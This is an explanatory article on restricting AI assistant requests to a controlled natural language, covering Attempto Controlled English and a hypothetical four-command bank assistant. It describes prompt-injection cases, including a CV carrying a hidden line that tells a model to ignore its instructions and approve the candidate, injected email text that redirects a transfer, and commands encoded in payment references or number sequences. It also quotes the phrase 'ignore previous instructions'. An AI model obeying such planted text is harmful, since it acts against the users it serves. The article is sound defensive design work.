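# Restricting user requests to a controlled natural language: determinism, prompt injection and lost expressiveness

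## What is a controlled natural language, and how could it restrict requests to an AI system?

A controlled natural language (CNL) is a version of a human language, such as English, whose designers have deliberately restricted its vocabulary, its grammar or the meanings its words may carry. Ordinary speakers of the full language can still read it. The first CNLs, from the 1930s onward, were meant to help people with different native languages understand one another. Later ones made technical manuals easier to translate, and since the 1990s many have let people write statements that a computer can turn into logic.

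Designers of AI assistants could require every request to belong to a small language with known meanings. The assistant might then behave more predictably, and text planted by an attacker might no longer be able to redirect it.

### What counts as a controlled natural language

Kuhn, in *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* (2014), collected 100 languages of this kind based on English and found no agreed definition of them. Earlier authors had often called a CNL a subset of a natural language. Kuhn objects that many CNLs depart slightly from normal grammar, or add brackets and colours to make a sentence clearer, so they are not strictly subsets. His own definition has four conditions:

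1. The language has exactly one natural language as its base.
2. It differs from that base mainly by being more restrictive in vocabulary, grammar or meaning.
3. It stays natural enough that people who speak the base language can largely understand it by intuition.
4. Somebody designed it on purpose.

Esperanto fails the first condition because it draws on several languages. The language that specialists develop among themselves fails the fourth because nobody deliberately defined it. Kuhn left the second and third conditions vague on purpose because he saw no sensible place to set a precise boundary.

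A controlled vocabulary is a standard list of approved terms, such as a thesaurus, with no rules for combining them into sentences. Many CNLs contain one. An ontology is a formal list of the kinds of things, relations and actions that a system recognises. It might record that pizzas have toppings and that fish is a topping, but it doesn't specify how to word a statement about pizzas. The Manchester syntax, a notation for ontologies, describes a pizza without fish as "Pizza and not (hasTopping some FishTopping)". The words are English, but Kuhn does not count the notation as a CNL because the sentence is built like a formula.

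Kuhn excludes the programming language COBOL for the same reason. Its statements use English words in an order that no English speaker would choose ("PERFORM P WITH TEST BEFORE VARYING C"). Other authors do call COBOL a CNL, but the disagreement is a matter of degree. Kuhn places languages on a five-step scale of naturalness, and COBOL is one step below the level he requires for a CNL.

Of the 100 languages, 45 aim at human comprehension, 22 at translation and 54 at formal representation, which includes texts that a computer executes. Seventeen languages aim at both comprehension and translation, but only three combine comprehension with formal representation. Basic English, published in 1930, allowed 850 root words, only 18 of them verbs. The machinery maker Caterpillar introduced its Fundamental English in 1971 so that mechanics who between them spoke more than 50 languages could use its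 service manuals without translation. Aerospace firms use ASD Simplified Technical English for both comprehension and translation. Attempto Controlled English (ACE), from the University of Zurich, is designed for formal representation, and a program translates it sentence by sentence into logic.

To restrict what reaches an AI system, a designer needs a closed language, meaning a set of permitted requests fixed in advance by a grammar and a vocabulary, so that a program can accept or reject any input. A one-page grammar can permit endlessly many requests, and a program can still check any input against it. Not every CNL is closed. Caterpillar's rules included "Make positive statements" and "Avoid long and complicated sentences", and no program can determine whether a given sentence obeys those two rules. The company dropped the language in 1982, partly because it could not enforce the guidelines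 in the documents its writers produced.

### Models, agents and prompt injection

A language model is a program that continues text. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes which token is likely to come next, appends one and repeats. A chat assistant is a language model that is given a good deal of text as input. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on these systems, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) divide that text into three parts: the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions; the user's message; and data, such as retrieved documents, web pages or the output of other programs.

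NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a language model, uses the output to select and call a function with particular inputs, and puts the result into the next prompt. These functions, called tools, might send an email, run code or move money.

Prompt injection is text that makes the model depart from its assigned task. It is direct when the user supplies the text, such as by telling a shop's assistant to ignore the shop's discount rules. It is indirect when the text arrives inside third-party content, in which case the user is often the victim. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its instructions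 and approve him for interview. That line may decide his score even though he never uses the recruiter's system.

A jailbreak differs from prompt injection, though the two overlap. It targets the model's safety training to obtain content that the model would otherwise refuse to produce. The hidden line in the CV doesn't request anything forbidden, but following it would serve someone other than the user.

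Direct and indirect injection both work because everything in the model's input, whoever wrote it, arrives as one stream of text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes that stream as divided by labels into roles, such as user and tool. The labels do not isolate one role's text from another's. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that the same layers of the network process trusted and untrusted text, with no hard boundary between instructions and data.

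The same fault occurs in SQL injection, where a visitor to a website types database code into a form and the site pastes it into a query that the database then runs. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries. They fix the structure of the query first and pass the visitor's text separately, as a value that the database engine can never interpret as an instruction. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent, because they only predict the next token and have no internal distinction between instructions and data. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in any model that maps instructions and data into one shared representation without some enforced separation between them.

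Better training has made successful attacks rarer but has not ended them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's own August 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. About 0.05% of direct attacks written by the company's automated attacker succeeded, compared with an average of 3.77% of indirect attacks. These are success rates per attempt in test environments, so they do not give the odds of a breach in ordinary use. An attacker can also try repeatedly, and 18 independent attempts at a 3.77% success rate would give a roughly even chance of at least one success. Damianakis and Psounis report broad agreement in the field that prompt injection can be contained in practice but not solved.

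*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that the impossibility proof covers models that lack an enforced separation between instructions and data, and does not rule out building one elsewhere in the system. The obstacle it identifies is that ordinary language, unlike a database query, has no grammar that separates commands from values. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise attributes the problem to the use of natural language in these systems as data, instruction, policy, evidence and plan all at once. A closed language would give instructions a distinct form that a program outside the model could check.

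### A bank assistant with four commands

Suppose a bank offers an assistant that can do four things for a customer. The customer has three accounts, five saved payees and two cards. Transfers must be whole amounts from 1 to 500 pounds, and a transaction list can cover any one of 12 months.

| Command | Choices | Permitted requests |
|---|---|---|
| Show the balance of *account* | 3 accounts | 3 |
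| Transfer *amount* from *account* to *payee* | 500 amounts × 3 accounts × 5 payees | 7,500 |
| Freeze *card* | 2 cards | 2 |
| List the transactions of *account* for *month* | 3 accounts × 12 months | 36 |

The language contains 7,541 requests. The words in italics are slots, the places in a command that take a value. Every slot is closed, meaning that its values come from a fixed set. The bank can therefore check whether a request belongs to the language with a validator, an ordinary program that contains no language model. "Transfer 50 pounds from the current account to Maya" passes if Maya is a saved payee. "Transfer 501 pounds from the current account to Maya" fails, and so does "Freeze everything".

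If the bank let customers attach a message to each transfer, the message would be an open slot, one that accepts free text. The validator could still check the message's position and length, but it could not guarantee that the contents were safe.

The four commands form a very small CNL when they are written as English sentences. A programmer might prefer to store them as typed function calls, such as transfer(current, Maya, 50). Those would fail Kuhn's third condition because they do not look like English, but they would permit the same 7,541 requests. The English wording matters to the customer who has to use it, but it does not affect the scheme's security, which depends on the closed set of requests.

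### Three designs

In direct entry, the user writes or picks requests in the closed language. Ford engineers have done this since 1990, writing assembly instructions in the company's Standard Language, such as "OBTAIN ENGINE BLOCK HEATER ASSEMBLY FROM STOCK". A parser checks each sentence against the rules, and the system works out the parts needed and the labour time. In Drafter-II, a research system that Kuhn also describes, users build sentences by choosing from options instead of typing. The user starts with "Schedule this event by applying this method", replaces "this event" with a choice such as "the appointment", and does the same for "this method". The system converts the finished sentence into program code and runs it.

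At the bank, direct entry would mean typing one of the four commands or filling in its slots from menus. No language model has to interpret the request, so there is no model for a prompt injection to target. The drawback is that a banking app with four buttons offers the same thing, and a customer who wanted to talk to an assistant in her own words gains nothing.

Translated entry lets her use her own words again. She writes "send Maya the fifty quid I owe her, from my current account", a language model translates this into the transfer command, the validator checks the result, and ordinary software carries it out. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar design, the action-selector pattern, in which the model only turns a request into one or more predefined tool calls. Its example is a customer-service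 chatbot that can fetch a link to the last order, or direct the customer to the settings page for a password or for payment details.

The pattern also requires that the results of an action never go back to the model. At the bank, this matters for the fourth command. Anyone who pays money into the customer's account may be able to attach a message, which will appear in the list of transactions. The message can't affect a model if the software shows the list directly to the customer, but it could act as an indirect injection if a model receives the list to summarise it.

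Under translated entry, the customer's text still reaches a model, along with anything she has pasted into it. The model may mistranslate the text, or an attacker's words may steer it. Its output must be one of the 7,541 permitted requests, but that could be a transfer of 500 pounds where she meant 50, or a transfer to the wrong payee. This is a valid but wrong command, one that passes the validator but is not what the user meant or what anyone should be allowed to trigger. The validator cannot detect the error because it only checks whether the command fits the grammar.

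The remaining design controls the style of a prompt but does not limit what it can ask for. A person or a program rewords the prompt into a more regular form, and the model processes the result like any other text. *When Prompt Engineering Meets Software Engineering* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such prompt language, CNL-P, which has a written grammar and a tool that checks prompts for errors. The regular form may well help a model to produce better answers. However, several places in the grammar accept any run of words, so an attacker's sentence can appear in a well-formed prompt, and the grammar does not limit what the model does once it receives that prompt.

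Only direct entry and translated entry close the language, because in both a program can reject a request before anything acts on it. David C recommends this kind of deterministic safeguard, which sits outside the model and constrains what the system can do, over attempts to keep malicious text away from the model.

The system also rejects honest requests. The bank's customer cannot ask the assistant to pay the rent only if 200 pounds would remain afterwards, or to find out why a shop charged her twice. Both requests are reasonable, but neither is among the 7,541 that the language allows. Any closed language therefore raises two questions. The first is what the restriction secures, given that an attack or a translation error can still produce a permitted command. The second is which requests it rules out and how often people would have needed to make them.

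## How does Attempto Controlled English give each sentence one meaning?

The bank listed its four commands and decided what each would do, so each has one meaning. ACE users instead compose their own sentences, of any length, and the Attempto Parsing Engine (APE) converts each accepted sentence into exactly one logical form. APE looks up the words in a lexicon and checks the sentence against construction rules, which exclude much of ordinary English. If an accepted sentence is still ambiguous in English, interpretation rules leave only one reading.

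ACE began as a language for software requirements. Fuchs and Schwitter presented it in *Attempto Controlled English (ACE)* (1996) with the specification of a simple cash machine. They banned modal verbs such as "might" and "must", which they took as a sign that the writer did not clearly understand the matter. Version 3, covered in Fuchs, Schwertel and Schwitter's *Attempto Controlled English (ACE) Language Manual* (1999), still handled only singular nouns. Version 4 added plurals (Hoefler, *The Syntax of Attempto Controlled English*, 2004), and version 5 allowed modal statements (Fuchs, Hoefler and colleagues, *Discourse Representation Structures for ACE 5*, 2006). The latest version, 6.7, dates from 2013. Attempto's *APE Change Log* has one later entry for the parser, from July 2018, but it lists no changes. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the last upload to the parser's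 code repository to 21 April 2024 and lists the repository as not archived. Anyone can still download and run the parser, but the language appears not to have changed since 2013.

### Words and sentence patterns

*Attempto Controlled English for Knowledge Representation* (Fuchs, Kaljurand and Kuhn, 2008) divides the vocabulary into function words and content words. Function words, such as "a", "every", "if", "not" and "who", are built into the language, and users cannot add to them. The language omits some English function words, such as "hence" and "whom". Content words can be any English nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. The project's large lexicon has about 100,000 content words, and users can load their own entries, which override the shared ones.

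A lexicon entry records a word's grammar but not its meaning. For a noun, it gives the word's form, its gender and whether it is countable. A sample command in the parser's instructions defines two invented nouns, "mman" and "hhuman", so that the parser can process "Every mman is a hhuman" like any other sentence. The noun "narcissist" has no connection with the verb "like" until somebody writes "Every narcissist likes himself", and even then only a separate reasoning program uses that information. The parser gives "Mary sees a bank" one logical form, which contains the word "bank" but doesn't specify whether it means a riverbank or a branch office. ACE fixes how the words combine, but Fuchs and Schwitter left it to users to check ambiguous words.

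The construction rules define which combinations of words the parser accepts. A simple sentence consists of a subject, a present-tense verb, any objects the verb requires, and optional adverbs or prepositional phrases, such as "with a code" or "in the morning". Users build longer sentences from simple ones with "and", "or", "if ... then", negation and relative clauses. The parser rejects "There is a customer in the bank" because a prepositional phrase must attach to a main verb, and in ACE a "there is" sentence has none. It also rejects "There is every customer".

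When a sentence is rejected, the user at least knows that something is wrong. Other rules change the meaning of a sentence without any error message. In ACE, a steward who "waits on a table" is on top of the table, and to say that he serves it, the user has to write "waits-on" with a hyphen. Attempto's *ACE 6.7 Interpretation Rules* warn of a similar problem with passives. ACE requires every passive sentence to name an agent, as in "A card is entered by John". If the lexicon also lists "entered" as an adjective, the parser will accept "A card is entered", which the user may well believe is a passive, but will treat it as a description of the card, like "A card is green".

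### Discourse representation structures

The parser's main output is a discourse representation structure (DRS). The idea comes from Discourse Representation Theory, a linguistic account of how a sentence's meaning depends on the sentences before it. Linguists draw a DRS as a box with two parts. The top part lists the discourse referents, which are variables for the things the text has introduced, and the bottom part lists the conditions those referents must meet.

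"A customer waits" introduces a customer, A, and an act of waiting, B. The conditions are that A is a customer and that B is a waiting by A. If the next sentence is "He is tired", the parser matches "he" with A and adds the new conditions to the same box. A DRS is a variant notation for first-order logic, the standard logic of statements about individuals. To convert this one, put "there is" (∃) before each referent and join the conditions with "and" (∧):

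∃A ∃B (customer(A) ∧ wait(B, A))

A box can contain other boxes, marked with "not" or joined by "or" or "if-then". "Every man sleeps" needs two inner boxes joined by an arrow, with a man in the left one and his sleeping in the right one. Fuchs and Kaljurand (2006), in *Logical Background*, convert this sentence step by step. A referent in the left box becomes "for every" (∀), and a referent in the right box stays "there is". In simplified notation the result is:

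∀A (man(A) → ∃B sleep(B, A))

They then define the meaning of an ACE text as the meaning of the formula at the end of this chain.

The parser prints a less familiar notation. *Discourse Representation Structures for ACE 6.5* (Fuchs, Kaljurand and Kuhn, 2009) writes card(A) as object(A,card,countable,na,eq,1). The English word is now a piece of data inside a predefined predicate, "object". The entries after it record that cards can be counted, that no unit of measurement applies ("na"), and that the number equals 1. Verbs go into another predefined predicate, so predicate(C,enter,A,B) describes an act C in which A enters B. Because the language uses a small number of such predicates, a programmer can write general axioms about them instead of separate axioms for every noun and verb.

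*Controlled Natural Languages and Default Reasoning* (2019) objects that these clauses are not first-order logic in the usual sense, because they treat the number of things as if it were an adjective on the noun. In practice, "2 cards" becomes a single referent with a 2 in its last place, and a general-purpose theorem prover cannot infer from this alone that there are two separate cards. Fuchs and Kaljurand's reasoning program, RACE, needs additional axioms and program code to handle plurals and numbers. Any other software that receives ACE's output has to follow the same conventions.

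### A worked example: "A customer enters a card with a code"

An English reader can take this sentence in at least three ways:

1. The code belongs to the act of entering, so the customer uses a code to enter the card.
2. The card has a code on it.
3. The customer enters two things, a card and a code.

People choose between the readings using what they know about cards and codes. The parser lacks this knowledge, so it applies the rule that prepositional phrases modify the verb and not the noun, which leaves only the first reading. Phrases with "of" are an exception. In "a customer of John", the phrase "of John" modifies "customer".

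Fuchs, Kaljurand and Kuhn's report includes the structure for "John enters a card in a bank". By the same pattern, the sentence about the customer has four referents, A, B, C and D, and five conditions:

| Condition | In words |
|---|---|
| object(A,customer,countable,na,eq,1) | A is one customer |
| object(B,card,countable,na,eq,1) | B is one card |
| predicate(C,enter,A,B) | C is an act of entering, in which A enters B |
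| object(D,code,countable,na,eq,1) | D is one code |
| modifier_pp(C,with,D) | C takes place "with" D |

In first-order logic with ordinary predicates, this is:

∃A ∃B ∃C ∃D (customer(A) ∧ card(B) ∧ enter(C, A, B) ∧ code(D) ∧ with(C, D))

The last condition resolves the ambiguity by linking the code to C, the entering. No condition links the code to B, the card, so a reasoning program could not conclude from this sentence that the card has a code. The notation has a predicate that links one object directly to another, but Fuchs and colleagues reserve it for "of", so the phrase cannot go anywhere else.

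A user who means the second reading has to write "A customer enters a card that carries a code". A relative clause always attaches to the noun just before it, so the final condition becomes predicate(E,carry,B,D), which connects card and code. For the third reading, the user writes "A customer enters a card and a code". In the 1996 version, this meant two acts of entering, one for each object. In version 6.5, the card and the code form a group that the customer enters in a single act. Each version gives the sentence one meaning, but the two meanings differ, so a system that depends on ACE also has to keep to one version.

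Fuchs and Schwitter used almost the same sentence in 1996 and conceded that the reading their rule selects is probably not what the user intended. To choose a more likely reading, the parser would need information about cards. In their 2008 course, Fuchs and colleagues describe the method's lack of need for knowledge of the subject or the context as an advantage.

### Pairs of sentences that differ by rule

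"A cat is an animal" sounds like a general truth about cats. In ACE the word "a" always means that there is one, so the sentence states only that some cat is an animal. For the general truth one has to write "Every cat is an animal":

∃x (cat(x) ∧ animal(x))

∀x (cat(x) → animal(x))

If a bank employee writes "A customer has a daily limit", the sentence records a limit for one unnamed customer, so a program that reasons from it cannot infer that any other customer has a limit.

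ACE also has a default reading for plurals, which treats the items as a group. "A clerk enters two cards" describes one act involving both cards, while "A clerk enters each of two cards" describes two acts. Similarly, "Two customers receive a refund" means that they share one refund. Fuchs and colleagues go through eight readings of "2 girls lift 2 tables" and give an ACE wording for each. The plain sentence means that both girls lift both tables in a single act. "Each of 2 girls lifts 2 tables" means that each girl lifts separately, possibly with different tables, so there may be four tables in all. If the tables must be the same for both girls, the writer needs "There are 2 tables such that each of 2 girls lifts the tables". ACE can express all these meanings, but writers need to know which one the plain sentence has in order to choose the right wording.

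The order of words decides which quantifier ("every", "a", "some") governs which. Hoefler explains the principle with the textbook case "Every man loves a woman", which in English may or may not be about the same woman. In ACE a quantifier takes effect at the place where it stands and normally governs the rest of the sentence. "Every" comes first, so each man may love a different woman:

∀x (man(x) → ∃y (woman(y) ∧ loves(x, y)))

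To say that one woman is loved by all, the writer moves her to the front, as in "There is a woman that every man loves":

∃y (woman(y) ∧ ∀x (man(x) → loves(x, y)))

In ACE, "and" binds more tightly than "or", and a comma before either word makes it bind less tightly. In "A customer shows a passport or shows a licence and types a code", a customer who shows a passport does not need to type the code, because "and" joins the code only to the licence. With a comma before "and", the customer has to type the code whichever document he shows. The word "that" determines how much of a sentence is negated. "It is false that a man waits and a dog barks" negates only "a man waits", so it still means that a dog barks. Repeating "that" before "a dog" extends the negation to the two clauses together.

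A pronoun refers to the most recent accessible noun phrase that agrees with it in gender and number. A noun phrase is accessible if it is in the same box as the pronoun or in any box around that one, and a pronoun in a "then" part can also refer to noun phrases in the "if" part. "If a customer has a card then he enters it" is therefore accepted. "John does not enter a card. It is correct" fails because the card exists only inside the negated box, which leaves no card for "it" to refer to. "Every customer has a card. It is correct" also fails, because there could be many cards. Proper names are always accessible, so a later sentence can refer to Mary even if the text has only mentioned that John does not see her. The parser also rejects "John sees his wife", because "his" cannot refer to the subject of its own verb. If the wife is John's, the sentence has to be "John sees his own wife".

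ACE's choice of the most recent noun phrase can surprise a reader. In the 1996 cash machine specification, the customer enters a card and a personal code, and the next sentence begins "If it is not valid". Many people would be unsure what "it" refers to, but ACE picks the code because the code came last. ACE treats phrases with "the" the same way. After a blue ball and then a red ball, "the ball" is the red one. If the text has mentioned no ball, the parser treats "the ball" as "a ball" and introduces a new one. Versions differ on this too, as in 1996 Fuchs and Schwitter took such a phrase to refer to a unique object.

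### Questions, commands, unknown words and quotations

Questions use the same conditions as statements, inside a box marked QUESTION. "Who enters what?" is represented as an act of entering with two unknowns, query(A,who) and query(B,what), and a reasoning program looks for values that fit the text's statements. When the 1996 system was given the cash machine text and the question "Who enters a card?", it returned "[a customer] enters a card".

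A command starts with the name of the addressee and ends with an exclamation mark. "John, identify a car!" becomes a box marked COMMAND, which contains a car and an act of identifying with John as its subject. Pronouns in later sentences cannot refer to anything inside that box, so the writer cannot use one to add that the car is red. Attempto recommends writing "John, identify the car that is red!" or introducing the car first, as in "A car is red. John, identify the car!"

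ACE gives the bank customer's request "Assistant, freeze a card!" one logical form, but freezing either of the customer's two cards would satisfy it. "Assistant, freeze the card!" means the same thing if no earlier sentence has mentioned a card, because ACE treats an unresolved "the" as "a". The four-command language avoided this problem because its freeze command had a slot that the customer had to fill.

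The parser does not carry out commands, so what happens to the customer's card depends on the software that receives the parser's structure and on how its programmers have connected the word "freeze" to an operation. The meaning of a sentence is usually defined by the conditions under which it is true, but this definition does not fit commands, which are neither true nor false. Fuchs and Kaljurand suggest defining meaning as the set of inferences that a program can draw from the sentence's logical form together with the rest of the text, which would cover questions and commands as well.

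If a word is not in the lexicon, the parser normally reports an error, with its location and a suggested remedy. The user can then label the word with its class. *Getting Started* (Fuchs and Kaljurand, 2006) gives the examples "v:google" for a verb and "n:kitkat" for a noun. An option also makes the parser guess the word class. The parser treats an unknown capitalised word as a proper name if it appears where a noun phrase belongs, so "Leonino sleeps" needs no entry for Leonino. The first pronoun that refers to the name determines its gender.

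These provisions suit a language for describing arbitrary subjects, but they mean that ACE as published is not a closed language. A designer who wants a closed language has to use a fixed lexicon, forbid the labels and leave guessing off. Even then, the parser would accept a transfer to "Mya" instead of "Maya" as a transfer to a new person named Mya. The bank's validator would reject it, because Mya is not among the five saved payees. An ACE-based assistant would need a similar check after parsing, against an ontology and a list of known names.

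Text in double quotation marks is a string, which serves as a complete noun phrase, as when a cash machine displays "Card accepted". The parser stores the string as one unit and does not analyse it, so an otherwise formal sentence can contain any characters inside the quotation marks.

### Paraphrases and the cost of deciding by rule

The parser can restate a text in ACE to show users how it has interpreted it. For "Every man is a human" it returns "If there is a man X1 then the man X1 is a human". The paraphrase is clumsy, but it shows the sentence's structure, and with longer sentences it can expose a mistake. Fuchs and colleagues compare two inputs that differ by one word. The paraphrase of "A customer inserts a card that is valid and has a code" ends with "The customer A has a code C". A user who meant that the card has the code can see that the parser has assigned it to the customer.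 If she inserts "that" before "has", the last sentence becomes "The card B has a code C". The 1996 system also put its substitutions in square brackets, so in the cash machine text the user could read "[the personal code]" where she had written "it".

Paraphrasing works less well for the sentence "The customer enters a card with a code." In 1996 the system's paraphrase repeated the sentence and added a pair of braces, "the customer {enters a card with a code}", to show that "with a code" modifies "enters" rather than "a card". A user who hasn't learned this notation will see her own words again and have no reason to object. The paraphrase is also written in ACE, and she will read it as ordinary English, with the same assumptions that misled her the first time.

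Fuchs and colleagues give a plainer example of such a misreading, "A man sees a girl with a green dress". English speakers understand that the girl has the dress. ACE instead attaches "with a green dress" to the verb, as it does "with a telescope" in "A man sees a girl with a telescope", so in the logical form the man uses the dress to see. Fuchs and colleagues acknowledge that the rules do not always lead to a natural interpretation and sometimes produce stilted English. They also leave open whether such rules can control every ambiguity, and whether the approach would still work for a larger part of English. Fuchs and Kaljurand had listed the same open problems two years earlier.

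In exchange, users get repeatability. The same text, read with the same lexicon by the same version of the parser, produces the same structure, whoever wrote it and whatever they meant. Attempto's change log records that the developers distribute a test set of about 3,500 short texts with the structures the parser should produce for them. The repeatability and the parser's reading of the green dress both result from the decision to ignore context. A parser that used context to associate the dress with the girl would have to infer what people probably mean, and its interpretation of the next sentence could differ from what its users expect.

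A request to an AI system can therefore become a valid but wrong command even without an attacker or a language model. The user writes a sentence, the parser accepts it, she approves a paraphrase that looks right to her, and the software acts on the reading she didn't intend. Fuchs and Schwitter wrote in 1996 that specialists need training before they can use a controlled language, including ACE.

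## What does a closed language guarantee against injected instructions?

A misread ACE sentence can trigger the wrong command by accident, but an attacker tries to trigger one deliberately by placing text where the system will read it. Web programmers dealt with a similar attack on databases, SQL injection, long before language models existed. Their remedies show what a closed language can achieve, although they do not work inside a model.

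### Keeping input in its place

The main example in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (Su and Wassermann, 2006) is an online shop that shows customers their stored credit card numbers. A customer chooses a card type, such as 2, and the site builds a database query that ends with "cardtype=2". If a visitor submits "2 OR 1=1" instead, the query ends with "cardtype=2 OR 1=1". Because 1 always equals 1, the condition holds for every row, and the database returns every card number in the shop. The programmer had neutralised quotation marks so that nobody could close a quoted value early and continue with code, but this attack works without quotation marks.

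A database parses a query into a tree, in which a condition divides into comparisons and each comparison divides into a column, an operator and a value. Su and Wassermann define a query as an injection attack if any piece of the visitor's input does not fill exactly one node of a kind the programmer allows. The input "2" fills one node, the value. In "2 OR 1=1", the 2 belongs to one comparison and "1=1" is another, so no single node covers exactly the input. The definition doesn't depend on suspicious words, because the same text, such as "DROP TABLE employee", can be harmless as a quoted value and destructive as a command.

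Su and Wassermann's program, SQLCHECK, puts markers around each input before the site builds the query. It then parses the result with a grammar that allows markers only around a single permitted unit, and blocks any query that fails to parse. They proved that this procedure allows exactly the grammatical queries that are not attacks under their definition. They tested it on five web applications, each written in two programming languages. It blocked all 36,848 attacks and allowed all 7,648 legitimate queries, taking about three milliseconds per query.

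Parameterised queries keep the visitor's input out of the query's text, which makes the check unnecessary. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide for web programmers, gives an example query that looks up a user's balance, with "?" as a placeholder for the name the visitor enters. If an attacker enters "tom' or '1'='1", the database searches for a user with exactly that name. Some parts of a query, such as the name of a table, cannot be parameters. For those, OWASP advises programmers to match the visitor's choice against a fixed list of expected values, as the bank assistant does with its closed slots.

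### Recognising the whole input before acting on it

Language-theoretic security extends this idea from databases to every program that accepts input. In *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, Momot, Bratus and colleagues ask designers to define acceptable input with a grammar, keep that grammar as simple as possible, and have a dedicated parser fully validate the input before any other code uses it. The movement's site, LANGSEC, summarizes this rule as "Full Recognition Before Processing!"

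The opposite practice is "shotgun parsing", in which programmers scatter input checks throughout the processing code. Such a program may act on the first half of a message before it finds that the second half is invalid. Given "Freeze the debit card and transfer 900 pounds to Maya", it might freeze the card before rejecting the amount. The bank's validator rejects the whole request. Momot and colleagues examined 47 vulnerabilities reported in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, between January 2015 and June 2016. They estimated that a design free of shotgun parsing and related faults would have prevented 35 of them.

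Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) apply the rule to SQL in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*. Each application needs only a small part of SQL, so its designers can define that part as a separate language and generate a parser for it. Sassaman and colleagues say this offers complete security from SQL injection, but they do not claim that a correct parser makes the rest of a system safe.

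They also warn about systems in which two programs read the same input differently. Some programs read a website certificate for "www.bank.com", a zero character and ".badguy.com" as belonging to badguy.com, while others stopped at the zero and accepted it as the bank's. A closed language has the same weakness if the validator reads "5,00" as five pounds and the payment software reads it as 500. The bank can avoid this by having the validator pass on the parsed command, with its account, payee and amount as separate values, instead of the original text. Poll (2018), in *LangSec revisited*, recommends structured values over strings because a string has to be parsed again wherever it arrives.

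### Where the comparison with SQL fails

Parameterised queries depend on a distinction between instructions and data that language models lack. Programmers can label text as data, train the model to prioritise instructions, or search the input for attacks, but David C argues that these methods only add the distinction on top of a system that does not have it. Blocking phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" is especially weak because an attacker can reword them endlessly.

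David C therefore describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but for a language model he advises them to plan for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use.

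A closed language is useful under that assumption. In translated entry, the model's output goes to ordinary software, which can parse it as strictly as any database query. The parser can therefore enforce the boundary that nobody can build inside the model.

### The guarantee, and its size in bits

The guarantee can be stated exactly. *Whatever the input contains and whatever the model outputs, the system executes one member of the fixed set or does nothing.* In symbols, let L be the set of permitted commands, x any input and M(x) the model's output:

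- if M(x) ∈ L, the system executes M(x);
- if M(x) ∉ L, the system executes nothing.

These lines do not depend on any property of M, so they hold even if an attacker controls the model completely. They require that the validator is correct, that the software behind it interprets each command the same way, and that the model has no other route to an action. A bank that also gave its assistant a web browser would lose the guarantee. The guarantee does not cover which member of L the model selects or what the assistant writes on the screen.

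For the bank, L has 7,541 members. Selecting one of N items takes log₂ N bits, where a bit is one yes-or-no choice, so selecting a command takes log₂ 7,541, or about 12.9 bits. This measures how much an attacker can express through the assistant's actions, but not how much harm those actions do, since a balance request and a transfer of 500 pounds each count as one command.

Now suppose the bank adds a payment reference to each transfer. According to TrueLayer's *Character limitations in payments*, the usual limit is 18 characters. If the bank allows 26 capital letters, ten digits and the space, there are 37 symbols, and the number of possible references is 37¹⁸:

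| What an attacker can choose | Possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One of the original commands | 7,541 | 12.9 |
| A payment reference | about 1.7 × 10²⁸ | 93.8 |
| A transfer with a reference | about 1.3 × 10³² | 106.6 |

One short text field holds about seven times as many bits as the entire original language, which is enough for an instruction such as "FREEZE EVERY CARD" (17 characters). The payment software only prints these words as a label on a statement, so they are harmless there, but they could become an injection if a language model later reads the statement. ACE's quoted strings are open slots of the same kind.

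Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, use this difference to let a model act on information from untrusted text. One model reads the text but has no tools. It may send a second model, which has tools, only integers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. None of these can express a command in the way a sentence can. The researchers also limit the length of lists, because a long series of harmless values can encode text. For example, transfers of 6, 18, 5, 5, 26 and 5 pounds spell "FREEZE" if each number stands for a letter's place in the alphabet. A single integer with no upper limit could also encode a sentence, so a designer should limit its range too, as the bank does with its ceiling of 500.

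### Harm from permitted commands

Suppose the customer pastes an email from her builder into the assistant and asks it to pay the 50-pound deposit. Hidden text in the email leads the model to output "Transfer 500 pounds from the savings account to Maya". The validator accepts this command because it is valid, even though it isn't what she asked for. The guarantee does limit the damage, because money can go only to the five people she has already saved, and a single transfer can't exceed 500 pounds. An attacker who isn't among the five can't receive any money, but he can still have her cards frozen while she is abroad.

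The formal work on injection doesn't address this problem. Jacob and colleagues exclude attacks that mislead a model with false information. In their shopping example, the model without tools turns each product review into scores, so instructions in a review can't reach the model that buys things. But a review that praises a bad product can still get a 10. Su and Wassermann similarly trust the parts of a query that the programmer wrote, even if the programmer mistakenly included a command to delete a table.

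How much an attacker can do therefore depends on how narrowly the designer defines each command, and listing the permitted commands by name is not enough. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) built an environment with 12 tools, such as sending email and changing equipment settings, and 33 working variants of attacks on them. Some variants added a recipient to an email or disguised a web address. A program that checked only whether the tool was approved would have admitted 27 of the 33. Simple checks on the values in each call reduced this to 18, and more careful ones to 6. Only one variant passed when the program limited each call to what the current task needed and controlled where confidential data could go. Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that further checks on the values cannot prevent the permitted but dishonest actions that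 remain, such as writing a false report or putting a phishing link in an email to an approved recipient.

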